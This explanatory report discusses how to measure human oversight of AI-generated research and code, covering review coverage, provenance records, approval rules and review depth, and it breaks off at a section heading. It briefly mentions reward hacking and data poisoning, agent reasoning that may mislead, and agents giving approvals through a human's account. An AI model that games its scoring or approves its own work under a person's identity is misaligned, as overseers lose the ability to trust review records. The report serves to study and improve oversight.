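# Measuring How Much Human Oversight AI-Generated Research and Engineering Work Receives

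## What does it mean for people to oversee work that AI has produced?

Human oversight of AI-generated work is the part people play in understanding, checking and steering what AI systems produce. It is important in AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of developing and improving AI systems, because the companies that build the most capable models now hand much of that work to the models themselves. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports on the amended prospectus for the stock-market listing of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In it, the company says it does not expect to be able to let Claude build successive generations of frontier models safely without significant human oversight or understanding. To know how much oversight people actually provide, a company has to measure it.

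### From a request to a merged change

Software companies keep their source code in a shared codebase. To change it, an engineer prepares the changes separately and opens a pull request, a proposal that others can inspect before anyone merges the changes (accepts them into the codebase). Reviewers look at a "diff", which shows line by line what would be added and removed. This practice is much older than AI coding tools. Traditionally, a colleague read the diff, asked for corrections and approved it.

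Suppose an engineer at Anthropic notices that an export button has stopped working and asks an AI agent to fix it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by itself, reading files, editing them and running commands. Anthropic's programming agent is Claude Code, and the team that develops it uses Claude to write about 90% of the product's code. In October 2026 the team described the steps such a change goes through, and @IT's *まだPRで疲弊してるの？*, a Japanese trade-press summary, lists them in order.

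Before the pull request is opened, the agent finds the bug, edits the code, builds the program and runs the tests. It also runs a linter, a tool that flags suspicious or badly formed code. Another agent, which starts without the session's history, then reads the diff. After the pull request is opened, the company's servers run a fixed set of automated checks, including tests on every platform the product supports, and any failure blocks the merge. Several Claude agents search the change for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each suspected bug. Only bugs with enough votes appear as comments, ranked by severity. A separate automated security review also runs. Every comment blocks the merge until someone fixes the problem or closes the comment with a reason.

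A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, then assigns the change a risk tier, which determines how many people must approve it. Low-risk changes, such as documentation, wording or features for internal use, need no human approval if they have passed the automated reviews. Ordinary product changes need one approval, and the riskiest code needs two. Another classifier can call for human review even when the tier does not require it, and a person must always be involved in changes to some parts of the codebase. The repaired export button would probably count as an ordinary product change, so one person would have to approve it.

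After approval, the change enters a merge queue, which repeats the checks against the newest version of the codebase because two changes that pass separately can still break the product together. Anthropic's employees usually get new behaviour first, and the public gets it in stages. The author and an on-call engineer watch for problems and can switch off a feature or roll back the release.

Anthropic gives code review two purposes: to find problems before release and to spread knowledge of the code through the team. Automated checks can do much of the work of finding problems, but it is much less clear that they can help the team understand the code, because no one on the team learns how it works when one agent finds a bug and another fixes it.

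### Analyses and training logs

Code is the easiest output to follow because a pull request requires a decision at a known moment. Much of AI R&D has no such decision point. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely from the research organisation GovAI, divides the work into choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can take part in every stage. The paper lists three kinds of output that a company might sample and check: pull requests, analyses of experimental data, and logs of how a training run was monitored.

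An AI agent that analyses experiments might average and chart the results of forty runs, then conclude that one training method beats another. If it left out the runs that crashed, that conclusion could be wrong even though the code works and passes every automated test. A team might then spend months on the worse method.

Training-run logs are an even more unusual kind of work to oversee. A training run is the process, often long and expensive, of adjusting a model's internal parameters on large amounts of data. Someone has to watch for signs of failure and step in, which according to Chan and colleagues takes rules of thumb and decisions on the fly. When an AI agent does the watching, it leaves a log of what it observed, what it dismissed as harmless and what it restarted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a related case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands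 of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting after another, isolated an obscure debugging flag as the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The company would have expected this to take two to three days. The fix for such a fault can be tiny, so anyone judging whether the diagnosis was sound has to read the record of the search.

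### Oversight, demand, capacity and the gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight of the R&D process as the extent to which a person or organisation understands the process and exercises informed control over it to produce the outputs they want, for instance by reviewing AI-generated outputs for errors. The definition combines understanding, which is a state of the overseer, with control, which is something the overseer does. An engineer who approves a diff she cannot follow has exercised control, but that control was hardly informed. A colleague who knows that part of the code thoroughly but never opens the pull request has the understanding but has not overseen the change.

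Four further terms build on this definition:

- **Oversight demand** is how much oversight the work needs. It rises with the volume of output, the error rate and the stakes.
- **Oversight capacity** is the ability to oversee: expertise, staff time and tools.
- **Oversight achieved** is the oversight that people in fact carry out.
- The **oversight gap** is oversight demand minus oversight achieved.

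Suppose a team's AI-generated work needs 400 hours of competent review a week. The team has reviewers and tools for 300 hours but spends only 200, leaving a gap of 200 hours. Half of the gap comes from missing capacity (400 − 300), which the team could add only through hiring, training or better tools. The other half comes from unused capacity (300 − 200), which management could decide to use immediately. Hours are a poor unit because an hour of inattentive reading is worth little, and Chan and colleagues propose no common unit for demand and oversight achieved. For now, one can try to track whether the gap is growing or shrinking by using several indicators at once.

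Chan and colleagues mention money, time and negligence as reasons a company might leave oversight capacity unused. Reviewing a colleague's pull request, for example, takes time from one's own experiments. Leaving capacity unused can also be a deliberate policy. The Claude Code team treats human attention as scarce and, as @IT reports, wants most pull requests to merge with no more than one person involved, who may be the author, as long as incidents and reverted changes do not become more frequent. The team would say that low-risk changes create little demand for human oversight. If the classifier sorts risks correctly, that is right, and a missing approver adds little or nothing to the gap. If it sorts them badly, the missing approver is a real shortfall, but the count of approvals is the same in both cases.

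More fundamentally, people can disagree about the level of demand because they weigh the effects of oversight differently. Oversight makes the R&D process safer and gives outsiders some assurance, but it also costs money and can slow research. A safety researcher and a product manager may never agree on how many reviewers a training script deserves, but they can agree that it deserves more scrutiny than before if its error rate has doubled. Chan and colleagues therefore track changes in demand rather than its absolute level. The drawback is that a company could show a shrinking gap for several quarters while the gap remained dangerously wide.

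### How automation could widen the gap

AI agents increase the demand for human oversight because they work faster than people and produce more code, experiments and decisions that need review. At Anthropic, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Demand also rises if AI systems make more errors than people do. Chan and colleagues give several reasons why they might, including limited ability, training data poisoned by an attacker, and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its task is scored. If automation speeds up AI progress, individual decisions also matter more, because a decision to develop the next model could bring a larger jump in capability than it does today.

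AI-generated results may also be hard for people to understand, for example when they rely on new mathematics, and their errors may be hard to notice. Existing tests and review habits were developed to catch human mistakes and may be less effective at catching a model's. Fast progress can also make people careless by putting them under time pressure.

Companies might also employ fewer researchers, which would leave fewer people to check the work. But Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, according to Business Standard. That figure covers all staff, including sales, so it is weak evidence about researchers. Chan and colleagues themselves expect that human labour could become more valuable as long as some steps still depend on people. A fall in the number of researchers seems to be a concern for a later stage of automation.

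The loss of hands-on knowledge looks more immediate. People who no longer write code or run experiments may lose the familiarity that lets them sense when something is off. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of that codebase. That claim alone is weak evidence, because few engineers on any large product ever kept one. Anthropic has also published a more telling remark from an employee about days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This is one person's impression, but it describes someone who was nominally directing the work and did not understand it.

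### How automation could narrow it

Researchers who no longer have to write routine code could spend the time they save on review. Chan and colleagues add that researchers could just as well spend it making models more capable, which would increase the demand for oversight again.

Agents also leave far more evidence than people do. A human engineer's reasons for a change mostly stay in her head, whereas an agent produces logs, written reasoning and intermediate results that others can audit afterwards. Overseers can also monitor agents continuously, which human employees would not tolerate. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* reports that Anthropic screens every action of some 30,000 internal agents before it takes effect. However, an agent's written reasoning can be misleading or a justification after the fact.

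Better tools could make each hour of human review more effective, or replace some of it. Chan and colleagues draw an analogy with the move from assembly, a notation close to the machine's own instructions, to higher-level programming languages. These languages let developers write much more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend, even though they no longer inspect the machine instructions. But the analogy makes agents seem more reliable than they are. A compiler translates exact text by fixed rules and rarely has bugs, while an agent starts from a loose request and has to fill in what the engineer left open.

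Finally, AI may become more reliable, which would directly lower the demand for oversight. The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* relays a report that teams at Google used a newer model to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors. If total errors fell by 30%, errors per unit of code fell by almost half. If the 30% refers to the error rate, total errors fell by only about 5%, because there was more code. Either way, the engineers had about a third more code to review, and the figure can include only the errors that somebody found.

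Additional output creates demand for oversight as soon as an agent produces it, while freed hours, logs and tools add capacity but don't narrow the gap until somebody uses them. The case for optimism therefore depends heavily on greater reliability and on how companies use the time they save. Chan and colleagues leave open whether the gap will grow or shrink, and propose gathering evidence, for instance by tracking defects in AI-generated outputs according to how much review each received.

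### What the authorship figures count

Company leaders more often cite the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The company counts lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have also cited 90% or more, an estimate that includes scripts and experimental code. The production figure is more conservative, partly because the attribution system misses some of Claude's lines.

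Anthropic then stated in its prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not indicate how much of the code ships without human edits and does not define a contribution, which might be a line, an edit or a set of changes. Some of the rise from 80% to 90% could therefore come from a different way of counting.

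Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in *Cloud Next '26* (2026) that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers" in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. The share had been about a quarter in October 2024, according to Jacobs in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. For the wider industry, EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by the firm Sonar in which respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025. That figure is not comparable with Google's 75% because it includes code that AI only assisted with.

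OpenAI's figure is the least clearly defined. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in a spring 2026 talk that AI writes about 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026). The outlet notes that this could mean AI wrote 80% of the lines or had some part in 80% of the coding work, and it finds the second reading closer to Brockman's remarks. JBizNews' *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%* quotes him as saying that coding tools went from writing 20% to 80% "of your code" within a month. That wording describes what the tools can do for a programmer rather than how much of OpenAI's codebase AI wrote.

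The share of work written by AI, even if measured perfectly, does not show how much of that work people reviewed. Two companies might each merge 1,000 changes in a week, 800 of them written by AI. Engineers at one company read all 800 closely, while engineers at the other read 80 and leave the other 720 to automated checks. Both companies can truthfully announce that AI writes 80% of their changes.

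The remarks about people that accompany the figures reveal little about how closely anyone checked the code. Pichai said engineers "approved" it, but they could have done so after studying it or only glancing at it. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%* (2026) reports that Brockman also said OpenAI makes sure a human is responsible for all merged code. This establishes whom the company will hold accountable if something breaks, but that person may never have read the code.

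## How can a company count the share of AI output that a person has reviewed?

Review coverage is the share of AI-generated outputs that at least one person other than the author has reviewed:

**Review coverage = reviewed AI-generated outputs ÷ all AI-generated outputs**

The share is the number of AI outputs a person has reviewed divided by the total number of AI outputs, and both numbers are hard to get. The company has to establish the total first, because it can't calculate the share without knowing which outputs AI wrote.

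### Finding the work that AI wrote

A provenance record is stored data on which parts of an output AI wrote, which model wrote them, and in which session. Companies that lack such records have to reconstruct them.

One source is the session logs that coding agents keep. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) used them to study twelve weeks of work at Bashi AI, a London startup where he leads a three-person engineering team. He searched about 2,240 session files for commands that opened, approved or merged pull requests and matched each command to an event on GitHub, the platform that hosts the code. Of 342 pull requests that came from his account without any AI label, the logs showed that an agent had opened 330.

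The logs had large gaps, however. Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days, so none survived from the first eight weeks. Manji had logs only from his own computer, although the other two engineers also used agents. A command that opened a pull request does not show how much of the code the agent wrote, and a developer who copies code from a chat window leaves no agent log.

Labels take less effort, since an agent can add a line naming itself as co-author when it saves a set of changes (a commit), and that line stays with the code. At Bashi, 229 of 786 merged pull requests had such a label. Manji attributed another 428 to agents because they came from his account, which agents operated almost all the time. Counting labels alone would therefore have found only about 35% of the 657 agent-associated pull requests. Another 66 came from the engineers' accounts without a label, and he calls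 these "unmarked" rather than human-written.

A disclosure rule may lead more people to report their use of AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research that links disclosure policies in open-source projects to more disclosure of AI use. But projects that adopt these policies may already have had more candid contributors.

Missing labels can also bias the coverage rate. Suppose people reviewed 90 of a company's 100 labelled AI changes but only 60 of its 200 unlabelled ones. The company would report coverage of 90%, while the true figure was 50%. This pattern is plausible because a team that labels its AI work carefully probably reviews it carefully too.

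### Line-by-line records

Labels apply to a whole commit, which may contain both human and AI text. *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard from the AI coding tool maker Cursor, records the origin of individual ranges of lines. Each record identifies a version of the code and lists the files that changed. For each file, it lists the agent conversations that produced the changes and the range of lines that came from each one. It can also include the model, a link to the conversation, and whether each range is human, AI, mixed or unknown.

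To find out who wrote a line, an engineer uses the version-control system's "blame" function to find the version in which the line last changed. She then opens the record for that version and looks for the range that contains the line. She needs the record because blame does not show whether a person or an AI made the change, as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out. A record can also include a fingerprint of the text, so that software can recognise a block of code after somebody moves it.

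Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) names Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's coding agent Jules among the standard's backers. But Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, rated the standard only "Assess" in April 2026 and described interest from teams as early.

The "mixed" label is the weakest point for measuring review coverage. It covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited, and it does not show how much each wrote. If an engineer corrects three lines of a forty-line AI function, the company still has to decide whether to include the function in the total AI output when calculating the share reviewed. I would include it, since the AI wrote most of it, and report mixed code separately.

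Cursor also leaves open how to store the records and how to handle merges and rebases, in which developers replay their changes on top of a newer version of the code. A careless implementation could lose the attribution during these routine operations, just before the code reaches the shared codebase. One tool that follows the standard, described in PyPI's *agent-trace CLI*, stores its records on the developer's machine and by default writes nothing into the repository, so a company would have to collect them from every developer. The format also has no dedicated field for human review, so the company has to join the provenance records to the review records to compute coverage.

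### Guessing afterwards, or not guessing at all

Researchers who study public code usually have no provenance records, so they have to detect which work came from AI. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looked for the branch names, account names and commit data that known agents leave behind, and treated everything else as human unless GitHub marked the account as a bot. These rules are easy to audit, but they miss both agents that leave no signature and human pull requests that contain a lot of AI code.

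Labeling errors can be large. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) checked a dataset's 6,618 supposedly human pull requests and removed 1,044 of them, about one in six, as mislabeled. Most of those were the work of AI agents.

A company can also ask developers how much of their code AI writes. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports a self-reported average of 51.9% across more than 400 companies. DX, which measures developer productivity, warns that people may overlook the output of fully autonomous agents, or exaggerate their AI use if they think it will impress their managers. DX interprets the figure as the share of work that developers delegate to AI, so it is a poor denominator for counting reviewed code.

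Where AI writes nearly everything, a company can avoid much of this trouble by measuring review coverage for all its changes. Suppose AI wrote 90 of 100 merged changes and people reviewed 80 of the 100. Even if nobody knows which 90 AI wrote, people must have reviewed between 70 and 80 of them, so coverage of AI-written changes is between 78% and 89%. That range is narrow enough for many purposes. If AI wrote only 50 of the changes, the same 80 reviews could mean coverage anywhere from 60% to 100%, which is too wide a range to be useful.

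### What counts as a review

A reasonable rule is to count a change in the numerator only if a person other than its author examined the final version before the merge. An earlier approval isn't enough, because authors often keep editing after it.

Manji's procedure can check most of this automatically. For each pull request, a script looks for an approval that names the exact final version, comes from an account other than the author's and predates the merge. It ignores approvals that the reviewer later replaced or that someone dismissed. For 786 pull requests, this and a similar check on test results took on the order of a thousand read-only queries, so a company could run it regularly. Matching the exact version matters because, among 391 early merges at Bashi, 127 had some approval from another account before the merge, but only 105 had one for the version that was merged.

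Authorship is less obvious when an engineer asks an agent for a change and then reads the result. The engineer is an independent reviewer if the agent is the author, but she is checking her own work if the agent is a tool.

Agarwal and colleagues examined pull requests in 2,860 public projects that had both human and agent contributors, and averaged the rates across projects. For agent-written pull requests, 34.5% had no human review, 40.1% had review only from the person behind the pull request, and 25.4% involved somebody else. Independent review therefore covers 65.5% of these pull requests if the agent counts as the author, but 25.4% if it counts as a tool. For human-written pull requests, somebody other than the author took part in 48%, so independent review is more common for agents' work than for people's by the first count and about half as common by the second.

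A company should publish both rates. The stricter one is the better headline figure, because the person who gave the instructions is less likely than someone else to notice that they were wrong.

### One set of changes, four coverage rates

The company must next choose which unit to count. Suppose it merges 100 AI-written changes. People review all 90 of the changes that have 50 lines each, but none of the 10 that have 2,000 lines each. Coverage is 90% if the company counts changes, but about 18% (4,500 of 24,500) if it counts lines.

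Two more assumptions let us calculate two more rates. The first is that 20 of the changes touch high-risk code, such as the software that trains models, and that five of those 20 are among the large, unreviewed changes. The second is that the work consists of ten projects, each with nine small changes and one large one.

| Unit | Reviewed | Total | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Changes | 90 | 100 | 90% |
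| Lines | 4,500 | 24,500 | 18% |
| High-risk changes | 15 | 20 | 75% |
| Projects reviewed in full | 0 | 10 | 0% |

**Counting by change** is the easiest method, but it overstates review at a company whose reviewers avoid long changes. A company can also raise its rate by splitting reviewed work into smaller changes. Rates from different periods are harder to compare because changes are getting longer. DX found that the median pull request grew from 44 to 72 lines between July 2025 and June 2026.

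**Counting by line** accounts for the size of each change but treats all lines as equally important. If the ten large changes contained only machine-generated test data, skipping their review would be sensible and the 18% would cause needless alarm. A one-line change to a permission setting can do more harm than any of those ten changes.

**Counting by risk** comes closest to what a company wants to know, if someone has sorted the changes well. Agarwal and colleagues infer that projects already judge agents' changes by perceived risk. Among projects that merged some work unreviewed, 69% of agent-written changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 41% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rates were between 8% and 14%. Skipping review of tests is questionable, though, because a company that lets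 automated tests replace human approval depends on those tests, and a test that checks the wrong thing lets later errors through.

A company can **count by whole contribution**, grouping work by its purpose. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) defines a contribution as a self-contained piece of R&D work that changes what the organisation makes or believes, provided that some person or team answers for it. A new training recipe would be one contribution even if it took hundreds of commits or hundreds of agents working at once. This unit also fits experiments, which may have no pull request.

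The drawback of counting contributions is that people have to decide where each one begins and ends. At Bashi, agents built a redesign of the user interface as eight linked pull requests, then merged seven of them into the eighth, which added 1,325 changed lines to the main codebase. An engineer had approved each of the eight and then approved the combined version. This could count as eight reviewed changes or one reviewed contribution, and it is unclear how closely the engineer read the whole.

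No single unit is adequate. Measuring coverage by both change and line would reveal the problem in the example, and most companies could compute both from data they already have. For the riskiest work, I would add the rate by contribution.

### Permission lists

Unlike coverage, which describes what people did, a permission list describes what the rules require of them. Chan and colleagues propose that companies list the actions AI systems may take, such as changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models or opening sensitive data, and state what human review or approval each action requires by default, if any, along with important exceptions. They consider this fairly feasible, since a company that uses agents has to decide on their access rights anyway. The Claude Code team's risk tiers, which require zero, one or two approvers, amount to a permission list for merging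 code.

A company can use a list of the changes that need no human approval, together with the volume of work, to calculate what its coverage should be if everyone follows the rules. If 40% of changes need no human approval, required coverage is 60%. Actual coverage may be higher, because people read some exempt changes voluntarily, or lower, because managers grant exceptions. The list also helps explain a decline in coverage. If coverage falls from 90% to 60% just after the company exempts a new class of changes, the drop comes from that decision, but if the list has not changed, people are skipping reviews.

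Many companies may not have complete rules to compare with. In a survey sponsored by the security firm Black Duck, only 30% of development teams had full governance in place for AI coding (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind*).

Even a strict rule guarantees only that an approval exists. Chan and colleagues warn that approval may be perfunctory, and Bashi is a more extreme case. From 3 October 2026, GitHub blocked any merge into Bashi's main codebase without an approval from an account other than the author's. All 263 merges up to 16 October, excluding automatic updates, met this condition, so recorded review coverage was 100%.

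For 71 of them (27%), however, the only valid approval came from an agent working through Manji's account. Sometimes the agent was passing on his decision and sometimes he had left the decision to the agent, but he kept no record of which. GitHub displayed all 71 as ordinary approvals by the technical lead. The other 192 had valid approvals from the engineers' accounts, but one engineer used agents to read the changes and draft the reviews, then checked the findings. That engineer reported usually reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line."

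One three-person startup cannot show how common the practice is, but it does show that all the usual evidence of human approval can be present when nobody knows whether a human decided. Manji suggests giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from a list of named people whose credentials no agent can use. Without some such separation, a company cannot rule out that agents gave some of the approvals it counts as human review. Even with it, the count may include changes that a person approved without opening.

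### What studies and surveys have found

Published coverage rates come mostly from public projects on GitHub and vary widely. Duma and colleagues studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. About 61% had no recorded review, another 23% had comments only from AI agents, and 16% had some human participation. The count leaves out cases where a maintainer read the change and accepted it without comment, so true coverage was probably higher.

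In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. Low coverage in these projects therefore seems to reflect general habits more than leniency towards AI. However, about 26% of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human work. A company that counts every human comment as review would include those instructions.

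Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By February 2026 that share had fallen to roughly 12%, slightly below the rate of about 14% for human-written ones. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because it came mainly from people checking the work of their own agents. Review by a second person grew only modestly.

A third study, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), found that visible human involvement varied widely by agent. Researchers read 364 merged agent-written pull requests and found neither a round of feedback nor a commit by a reviewer in 288 of them (79%). One or the other appeared in 29 of 49 pull requests from GitHub's Copilot but in only 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Codex users may have settled problems with the agent before opening the pull request, where the researchers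 could not see it. A reviewer who read a change and found it correct would also leave no such trace, so the 79% does not measure how much code went unreviewed.

Surveys can cover private companies, but they rarely include questions about review by a second person. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* reports that fewer than half of developers in a survey by Sonar, which sells code-review software, said they review AI code before committing it, though 96% did not fully trust the code to work correctly. The article's headline gives the share who do not check as "nearly half", but the figure in the text implies more than half. A commit normally comes before the pull request, so a colleague may have reviewed the code later. The survey therefore measures whether developers check their own AI output, not review coverage.

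Other surveys measure how many organisations use AI-generated code, and their results vary widely. *AI-generated code risks reach security, legal, and compliance teams* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a survey by the software company Flux, which found that nearly half of organisations ran AI-generated code in production. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) reports a much higher share from a survey sponsored by TestMu AI, a testing company. The samples and questions differ, and neither figure shows whether anyone reviewed the code before it shipped. Flux also found, more relevantly, that close to a third of engineering leaders admitted they could not keep up with what changed in their code from week to week.

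## How can the depth of a review be measured?

Review coverage counts a glance the same as a detailed audit. Chan and colleagues warn that this makes companies hard to compare, because one may call a quick look "human review" while another reserves the term for a thorough examination. To fix this, a company needs a scale of depth and some evidence of where each review falls on it.

### Five levels of depth

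A simple scale has five levels, each of which can leave a different trace in a company's systems:

| What the reviewer did | Possible trace | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Approved without opening the change | An approval, but no record of the reviewer loading the diff | The reviewer may have seen the code on the author's screen |
| Skimmed it | Brief page views, often of only some files | A familiar change may need no more |
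| Read it line by line | Longer views of every changed file, sometimes comments on particular lines | The page may have stayed open during lunch |
| Ran the code | A download of the new version, then commands or tests from the reviewer's account | The reviewer may not have tried the cases that matter |
| Reproduced the result independently | A separate run with its own settings, data and output | The second run may repeat a mistake if it reuses the same code |

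Most of these traces exist only if the company decides to keep them, because reading without commenting leaves no record in a pull request's history. The company needs page-view logs to tell the first three levels apart, and records from reviewers' machines or test servers to identify the fourth. As the Bashi case showed, the logs also need to distinguish people from agents using their accounts.

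The levels are only roughly in order of depth. Someone who runs a program without reading it may notice a crash but miss a security hole, while a careful reader may find the hole but miss the crash. If the output is a claim that one training method beats another, repeating the experiment reveals far more than reading the script. A company should therefore record everything the reviewer did, not only the highest level reached.

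A reviewer who reads every line can still miss a problem if they lack the background. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (Casserini et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to speed up a product catalogue and queries the database directly, although the system's design requires all queries to go through one module. The tests pass, and the diff shows little more than a new import and a query. The agent openly describes the shortcut in its reasoning, but the diff doesn't include that reasoning. A reviewer who knew the design rule could have caught the problem from the diff, but one who didn't could have read every line and approved the change.

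### What the older research supports

Few companies have detailed traces, so researchers mostly rely on indirect signals such as comments and delays. Bodkin and colleagues justify these signals with two studies that predate coding agents. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* that reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. If so, the time reviewers spend and the questions they ask partly reflect their effort to understand it.

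The second study, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues' *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (2014), covered the open-source projects Qt, VTK and ITK. It found that participation in reviews predicted software quality, measured by defects that appeared after release. This finding is the better reason to care about depth, because it connects what reviewers do to the quality of the software.

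Neither study shows that a given number of comments or minutes is enough. The link between participation and defects is a correlation, which may arise because teams that discuss changes thoroughly also write and test their code more carefully. The correlation also comes from projects where people wrote the code and answered the comments. An agent can answer a comment within minutes without any person learning from the exchange.

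### Minutes per changed line

The most direct signal of a review's depth is the time the reviewer actively spends on a change, divided by the number of lines added or removed. Ten minutes on a 200-line change is three seconds per line. This measure is useful for spotting implausibly fast approvals, because nobody can read 2,000 lines of unfamiliar code in a minute.

Review time is a poor way to rank the depth of reviews that all took a plausible amount of time. An expert may need a fraction of a newcomer's time, and a confusing change takes longer to review than a clear one, whether or not it is correct. An eye-tracking study by Park and colleagues (2024) found that logical correctness made no difference to total review time, while code with less nesting (fewer conditions inside other conditions) needed shorter looks. A company that rewarded reviewers for spending more minutes per line would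 therefore partly reward unreadable code.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people read code differently when they think AI wrote it. In the study, 32 practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. Labels attributed some passages to an AI tool, although people had written all the code. Each passage had the label for some participants but not others, so differences in the code itself cannot explain the results.

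Participants looked longer at labelled passages. The difference was negligible for short, simple code but reached 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complex 25-line passage. But the distance their eyes jumped between points did not change. Shorter jumps usually indicate closer reading, so the researchers concluded that people had spent more time without being more thorough. Many participants still said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, which is a reason to be wary of reviewers' ratings of their own thoroughness.

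This conclusion depends on jump length being a good measure of thoroughness, but a person who pauses longer at the same points may be thinking harder. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not check whether participants found them, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the extra time helped. Chandrika and colleagues (2017), whom Khojah and colleagues cite, found that longer looks at buggy code correlated with finding more bugs. But people may also look longer at a line because they have already noticed something wrong with it.

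The time spent on a review also doesn't show what the reviewer was checking. Twelve of the 32 participants applied different criteria to labelled code. Those who trusted AI more focused on readability and consistency, while those who trusted it less focused on the logic. Two reviewers could spend equal time on the same change, and only one might notice that it computed the wrong number.

### Comments and review rounds

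Comments are easier to count than minutes because the code platform already stores them. Bodkin and colleagues count inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines:

**Comment rate = 1,000 × inline comments by human reviewers ÷ lines changed**

They include only merged changes that someone other than the author reviewed. They count at most 20 comments per reviewer on each pull request, so that one long argument cannot dominate the result.

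In Bodkin and colleagues' sample of open-source AI projects, ordinary changes received about 4 comments per 1,000 lines in early 2024, and the rate has fallen since. At the 2024 rate, a change of 72 lines, the median that DX reported for June 2026, would receive about 0.3 comments. Most changes of that size would therefore receive no comments, so the rate is informative only over many changes. The rate also depends on which lines are counted. Bodkin and colleagues include machine-generated files, which can add thousands of lines that nobody would expect a person to discuss.

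A comment shows that somebody engaged with the change, but it may not be criticism. People's comments in Duma and colleagues' data include "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), as well as the instructions to agents. The researchers first tried to separate such remarks from substantive feedback but gave up, partly because the people labelling the comments often disagreed. A company that tried to count only substantive comments could have the same trouble.

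A review round is one cycle in which a reviewer gives feedback, the author revises the change and the reviewer looks again. More rounds suggest that the reviewer kept following the change after the first look. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Reviewers may have been more demanding, the code may have been worse, or the agents may have needed several attempts to make one correction. Another round is also easier to request from an agent than from a busy colleague.

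### Requests for changes

On GitHub, a reviewer can approve a change, formally request changes, or only comment. A formal request for changes is stronger evidence of scrutiny than a passing comment, because the reviewer has declined to approve the current version. However, the request may concern something trivial, such as a variable's name, and the absence of a request does not mean that nobody looked at the change.

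Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in public projects during the first seven months of 2025. They compared the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth. Approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews, formal requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and inline comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. In the first tenth, about 61% of reviews commented without approving or formally requesting changes, so counting only formal requests misses much of the feedback.

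The researchers think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that people inspect a change less after seeing many acceptable ones. They point out that the agents' changes did not get smaller, and that approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to write fewer comments, which the researchers take as a sign of declining effort.

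That last argument is weak, because better code would produce the same pattern. If agents made fewer mistakes, a reviewer who worked as hard as before would approve more often and have less to comment on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, because they had no measure of code quality. Their results give a company reason to check experienced reviewers' work, but not to assume that those reviewers have become careless.

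The wording of comments doesn't reliably show how deep a review was either. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) analysed 10,104 inline comments from the same group of reviewers. Four measures of how varied, technical and actionable the comments were showed no significant decline as reviewers gained experience. A statistical model of the comments' meaning detected changes in individual reviewers' style, but it was poor at telling early comments from late ones. It scored 0.74 on a combined measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect and always guessing "late" scores 0.71. That margin is too small for a company to judge individual reviewers with such a model.

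### Time from submission to approval

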